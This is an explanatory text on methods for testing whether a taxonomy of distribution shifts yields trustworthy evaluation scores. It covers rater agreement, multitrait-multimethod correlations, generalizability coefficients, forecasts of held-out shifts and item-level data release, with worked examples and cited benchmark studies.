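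## How can a taxonomy be tested before its scores are trusted?

Even with a careful test for every axis, an evaluator still has to decide whether the axes make sense as a set. Anyone who relies on a taxonomy of shifts assumes that people can tell which axis a perturbation belongs to, and that different tests of the same axis rank models similarly. They may also assume that the overall ranking doesn't depend on which axes were included, and that the scores help predict performance under an untested shift. Evaluators can check each assumption separately. The first check needs only a few raters, but the others need scores from many models, preferably from unrelated developers.

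### Do raters agree about where a perturbation belongs?

If two evaluators put the same perturbation on different axes, readers can't compare their scores for those axes. For example, ImageNet-C classifies brightness as weather, but another designer could reasonably classify it as lighting.

To test for this, at least two people who didn't design the taxonomy independently classify a list of perturbations using written definitions of the axes. Their options include "several axes" and "none of these". They also need to know the base condition, because a purple carrot is a purely visual change only if the base instruction doesn't mention colour. For a taxonomy like that of Wiles and colleagues, they need a description of the training data too. Most of the perturbations should come from other people's test suites, since the designers' own examples will tend to fit the taxonomy.

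Raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of perturbations on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 robot perturbations into "visual" and "not visual", and each puts 80 under "visual". Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the raters agree on 84 perturbations, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Even with 100 perturbations, this estimate is fairly rough, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

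Experts with a shared codebook can often disagree. When Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks, they had a random sample of 46 papers coded twice, and the average kappa over 30 questions was 0.524. Their version of kappa sets chance agreement at 1/k for a question with k options, so on a question with four options, a kappa of 0.524 means the two reviewers agreed on about 64% of the papers.

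The support for published shift taxonomies described so far consists of correlations between models' scores, derivations from probability theory and reviews of earlier studies. None of these shows that an outsider would classify a new perturbation as the designers would. Unless that agreement has been measured, it's safest to treat a taxonomy's boundaries as one team's judgement.

No single kappa threshold suits every purpose, so the evaluator should choose one before the test. The evaluator should also report kappa for each axis, because the average can be good even when raters constantly confuse two axes. The designer can merge those axes or rewrite their definitions, but then has to repeat the test with new perturbations.

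High agreement shows only that the definitions are clear. Raters would agree almost perfectly about a taxonomy that sorted perturbations alphabetically.

### Two versions of each axis

An evaluator needs at least two versions of an axis, made in different ways, to find out whether it groups tests that belong together. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design for this called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure every trait by every method and put the correlation between each pair of measurements in a table.

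For the road camera, the "traits" could be tolerance of fog and tolerance of blur, and the methods could be artificial distortion and real photographs. Suppose an evaluator runs all four tests on 50 classifiers. The evaluator subtracts from each score what the classifier's accuracy on clear pictures would predict, and finds these correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | Artificial fog | Artificial blur | Real fog |
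|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur | 0.60 | | |
| Real fog | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Real blur | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The evaluator makes three comparisons:

- Same axis, different method: the two fog tests correlate at 0.70 and the two blur tests at 0.65. These correlations should be high.
- Different axis, same method: fog and blur correlate at 0.60 when both are artificial and at 0.55 when both are real. These should be lower than 0.70 and 0.65, and they are.
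- Different axis, different method: these correlations are only 0.30 and 0.25. Fog and blur therefore agree much more when they share a method, so part of each score reflects how somebody made or collected the pictures.

This taxonomy narrowly passes. If the correlations of 0.70 and 0.65 fell to 0.35 and 0.40, scores on artificial fog would correlate more strongly with scores on artificial blur than with scores on real fog. "Artificial" and "real" would then be better headings than "fog" and "blur".

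With 50 unrelated classifiers, sampling error gives a correlation of 0.70 a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the true correlation exceeds 0.60. Noise within each test also lowers the correlations. If half the variation in each fog score is noise, two tests of exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.5. An evaluator who finds weak agreement therefore has to check how repeatable each score is before concluding that the axis is at fault.

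The corruption groups of Laugros and colleagues meet part of this standard, because models' losses agreed much more within groups than between them. But software produced all of those corruptions, so the result doesn't show that the groups would hold for real photographs.

### What 56 benchmarks showed

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to ordinary language-model benchmarks. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning, and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias. They gave the same concept label to benchmarks with similar stated purposes, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

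They first removed eight benchmarks with unusable rankings. Four hardly separated the best model from the median one, and four ranked three models differently from an earlier study, apparently because models gave answers in the wrong format. The instructions for one of these four required single-word answers, although 52 of its questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Keeping such a benchmark could make a concept look incoherent because of a scoring fault.

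Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced different rankings. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many of the correlations between rankings were near or below zero. Capability benchmarks with the same label produced similar rankings, but a reasoning benchmark's ranking often matched a knowledge benchmark's just as closely. Only summarization benchmarks produced rankings distinct from those for other capabilities.

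Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them in two ways, with one shared ability score per model or with a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Using separate scores raised AUC by:

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from separate scores |
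|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and this pair needed separate scores more than any other. The method can therefore detect a large difference between concepts, which makes its failure to separate reasoning from knowledge more informative.

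Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient was slightly negative. Refusal benchmarks seem to use a language model as judge much more often than reasoning benchmarks do, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate completely. But one refusal benchmark uses multiple choice, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks.

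Keeping the questions the same gives cleaner evidence about format. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models scored 19.6 points better in the open-ended form on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but 9.2 points worse on a general-knowledge test. The two forms also use different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect both format and scoring. A gap that was the same for every model wouldn't affect rankings, but Gringras also found changes that differed between models. When a program split each sycophancy question into parts for separate calls to the model, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

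### Applying the comparison to shift taxonomies

Desai and colleagues had to use existing benchmarks, in which concepts and formats were unevenly mixed. The designer of a shift taxonomy can instead create every combination, for example by having both people and a language model reword a set of instructions, then doing the same for a second axis, such as added irrelevant detail.

They also checked doubtful labels by comparing a benchmark's average correlation with other benchmarks of the same concept to its average correlation with benchmarks of a rival concept. BBQ is meant to measure bias, but its accuracy scores had an average correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question describes two people going to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model could miss this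 through prejudice or poor reasoning. When raters disagree about where a brightness test belongs, the same calculation could show whether its scores correlate more strongly with those of the weather tests or the lighting tests.

Some of the findings don't transfer as easily. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so bias benchmarks can agree weakly without being badly built. "Fog" is less open to conflicting definitions, so if two fog tests disagree, the cause is more likely to be the software, the density of the fog or noise in the scores.

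High correlations between axes are also harder to interpret for shifts, because every perturbed test contains the same underlying task. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, but an evaluator of shifts has to remove the effect of base accuracy first, or almost any two axes will seem to measure the same thing.

Two axes may be worth keeping even if a test can't separate them. If fog and blur ranked classifiers identically, for example, the road authority might still need both scores to estimate its error rate.

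### Would another set of axes rank the models alike?

A taxonomy's designer usually chooses only a few of the possible axes. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests of people, is a method for estimating how much the results depend on that choice. Truong and Koyejo apply it to AI by testing models instead of people. An evaluator first estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores, then calculates how reliable different test designs would be.

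For models m tested on n_a axes with n_i items on each, the coefficient is:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_a n_i}}$$

- σ²_m is the variance between models in their average level across all the axes of interest.
- σ²_ma is the variance that arises because some models do unusually well or badly on particular axes.
- σ²_e is the remaining variance from item to item.

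G is the expected share of the variance in models' average scores that would carry over to another selection of axes and items. Suppose each item is a batch of about 50 pictures, scored as a percentage, and the three variances are 16, 24 and 40. With four axes and ten items on each, G is 16 / (16 + 6 + 1), or 0.70. Other designs give:

| Axes | Items per axis | Total items | G |
|---|---|---|---|
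| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 0.90 |

Doubling the items on the original four axes hardly helps, because it reduces only the last term. Even with unlimited items, G would stay below 0.73. Spreading the original 40 items over eight axes helps more than doubling their number. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks scored by a language model, where some of the error remains no matter how many items are run.

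To estimate the variances, the evaluator runs every model on every axis and carries out an analysis of variance. This produces a mean square for models (MS_m), one for the combination of models and axes (MS_ma), and one for the remainder (MS_e). If each axis has its own items, then:

$$\sigma^2_e = MS_e,\qquad \sigma^2_{ma} = \frac{MS_{ma}-MS_e}{n_i},\qquad \sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m-MS_{ma}}{n_a n_i}$$

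In the example, mean squares of 920, 280 and 40 give 16, 24 and 40 for the three variances.

The estimate of σ²_m can be very uncertain, because its precision depends on the number of models rather than the number of items. Gringras ran over 60,000 scored evaluations in the main study but tested only a handful of models. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This result gives no good reason to use the score for decisions about releasing a model, as Gringras also concludes, though it doesn't show that the score is worthless. An evaluator should therefore require the lower end of the interval, not just the estimate, to pass the threshold for the decision.

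It also helps to run the calculation on data that contain no effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) runs the same estimators on synthetic data of the same size with no effect of the measuring instrument. For a shift taxonomy, the equivalent would be to simulate models that don't differ from axis to axis and see how large the estimated σ²_ma still is.

### The assumption that axes are a sample

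The coefficient of 0.70 shows how well the ranking would hold on other axes only if the four axes are a sample from a defined universe. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explicitly assumes that its tasks and raters are representative samples from larger universes. Other researchers apply generalizability theory to conditions they chose themselves. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three prompting strategies as though they came from a broader universe of common strategies.

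Hand-picked axes violate the assumption. A designer may choose conditions that are easy to program, or keep the shifts on which standard methods do badly, as Clymer and colleagues did. The formula has no term for this kind of selection.

Adding similar axes causes a related error. Suppose the designer goes from four axes to eight by adding a near-copy of each, such as a second kind of motion blur. The formula for eight axes gives 0.82, but the copies are extra items on the original four axes, so the correct figure is about 0.71.

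One solution is to narrow the claim to a ranking of models on these four axes. A model's special strengths on them are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the term σ²_ma/n_a moves into the numerator as well, and G becomes (16 + 6) / (16 + 6 + 1), or 0.96. The same data therefore support a very reliable ranking on the four axes and a much less reliable one on axes in general. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of essay scoring. It limits its claims to one type of timed writing task and reports separately what happens if the tasks count as fixed.

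Alternatively, the designer can publish a list of, say, 60 candidate axes and draw eight at random. Conclusions drawn from those eight then extend to the other 52, but not to axes missing from the list.

A high coefficient also doesn't show that a suite measures robustness. If the evaluator uses raw accuracy, strong classifiers will probably do well on every axis, and G may be close to 1 because the suite has measured base accuracy eight times. A low coefficient is a problem mainly for someone who wants a single score. A large σ²_ma lowers the coefficient, but it also means that models have different strengths and weaknesses, which a developer looking for faults wants to know.

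G also concerns only differences between models. If fog is much harder than blur for every classifier, choosing one over the other doesn't change the ranking but strongly affects the average accuracy. An evaluator estimating average accuracy has to add the variance between axes, divided by n_a, to the error. If that variance is 60, the coefficient for four axes falls from 0.70 to 16 / (16 + 6 + 1 + 15), or 0.42.

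### Forecasting a shift left out

The most direct test of a taxonomy's usefulness is to predict a result that nobody used in building it. Suppose an evaluator has tested many classifiers on clear pictures, fog and frost, and has also collected labelled photographs taken in snow. If "weather" is a useful heading, fog and frost scores should improve the forecast for snow. The evaluator can:

1. fix the taxonomy and assign snow to an axis before looking at any snow scores;
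2. fit one forecast that uses only base accuracy and another that also uses the weather scores, on some of the classifiers;
3. apply both forecasts to the remaining classifiers, keeping related ones on the same side of the split;
4. repeat the process with other shifts left out.

A simple version of the fuller forecast for classifier m is:

$$\hat{y}_m = \alpha + \beta\, b_m + \gamma\, w_m$$

Here b_m is base accuracy, w_m is the average fog and frost score, and α, β and γ come from the classifiers used for fitting. The simpler forecast leaves out w_m and has its own α and β. The evaluator can then calculate how much the weather scores reduce the squared error on the remaining classifiers:

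$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat{y}_m^{\text{axis}})^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \hat{y}_m^{\text{base}})^2}$$

If the typical error falls from 4 points to 3, S is 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. A value of 0 means the weather scores didn't improve the forecast, and a negative value means they made it worse. To pass, a taxonomy should have values clearly above 0 for several left-out shifts. Beating a guess that ignores base accuracy isn't enough, because base accuracy alone often predicts shifted accuracy very well.

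Even a good value of S may not support the heading "weather", because any two extra tests might have helped. The evaluator should also try forecasting snow from blur and noise, for example, instead of fog and frost. If that forecast is equally accurate, the scores are useful, but grouping them under "weather" doesn't improve the prediction.

Wenzel and colleagues found that scores on other shifts help predict scores on a new one, which gives some reason to expect such forecasts to succeed. But this finding isn't a test of how a taxonomy groups the scores.

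Leaving out one of ImageNet-C's four blurs is an easy test, because three similar corruptions remain. A better test of how well the taxonomy would work for an unfamiliar shift is to leave out the whole blur group or use photographs from a new source.

Reynolds uses the term "projectibility" for whether evidence justifies a particular extension from observed to unobserved cases. On this account, calling a benchmark or taxonomy projectible requires saying what the extension is. An accurate forecast of classifier performance in snow supports using the weather scores for similar snow and similar classifiers, but it gives much less support for a claim about sandstorms or a new kind of model.

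### What evaluators publish now

Few benchmark papers contain enough information to run these tests. Just over half of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the first step in testing convergence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Random sampling was used to choose test items in 17.1% of the benchmarks, including 7.0% that used no other method. These figures cover benchmarks in general, and shift taxonomies might do better or worse.

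*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely publish each model's response to each item, along with the test conditions and scores. Its example archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

With only one average for each model and axis, a reader could calculate that G is 0.70 in the earlier example, but couldn't tell whether to add items or axes. The averages would vary by the same amount if σ²_ma were 24 and σ²_e were 40, or if σ²_ma were 0 and σ²_e were 280. Doubling the items would raise G only to 0.71 in the first case, but to 0.82 in the second.

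Item-level data can also reveal unintended groupings that an average over the whole test would hide. In a test of simple deduction about which animals are afraid of which, the paper grouped the items by how models' results varied across them. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models' scores therefore seemed to depend partly on which animals they tended to name, not only on their skill at deduction.

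Researchers can group perturbations by models' behaviour in this way and compare the groups with a taxonomy's headings, but the grouping method also needs testing. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) built a set of questions on four known subjects, including paraphrases and decoys that share many words but have different answers. They checked whether their method grouped the questions by subject rather than by shared wording. A designer of a shift taxonomy could plant several versions of fog among other perturbations and check whether the method groups them together.

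Developers may train on published items, deliberately or not, but the item-level paper argues that publication also helps developers filter the items out and outsiders check for contamination. The paper also allows for held-out items, restricted access and delayed release. Delay or restricted access seems especially sensible for a left-out shift, since training on it would spoil the forecast. The paper answers the complaint about extra work by noting that evaluators have already generated the responses, although someone still has to convert, check and store them.

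### When sound results don't combine

A taxonomy could pass all four tests and not support the conclusion a user wants. For example, the rater agreement might come from one set of perturbations, the correlations from another, and the forecast from a third, with different models. Reynolds notes that generalizability theory handles different conditions within one study, but gives no way to show that two studies concern the same universe. Running the tests on the same perturbations, models and scoring rules avoids much of this problem.

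Results can fail to combine even when the studies match. Suppose one study finds that classifiers with better fog scores make fewer errors on the motorway. Another finds that human reviewers catch 80% of the errors on the same frames from the same classifiers. It seems to follow that the classifier with the better fog score leaves fewer errors after review. But the reviewers may not be equally good at catching both classifiers' errors:

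| | Errors per 1,000 frames | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the better fog score | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Classifier with the worse fog score | 100 | 95% | 5 |

The reviewers catch 120 of the 150 errors, so the 80% figure is correct. But the classifier with the better fog score leaves five times as many errors, perhaps because its mistakes look more plausible.

Reynolds expresses the general problem with a benchmark result B, an outcome before review D, and a final outcome Z:

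$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

The first study estimates P(D|B), and the second estimates P(Z|D). The formula uses P(Z|D,B), which equals P(Z|D) only if the benchmark result adds no information about the final outcome once the outcome before review is known. To check this, the evaluator has to report the reviewers' success separately for each classifier.

The road authority could also avoid the chain by sampling its own frames, running one classifier with its usual reviewers, and counting the errors that remain. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the new evidence takes the place of the benchmark without confirming it. The authority would learn what it needs to know about that classifier on that road, but not whether it could have learned the same thing from the fog score.
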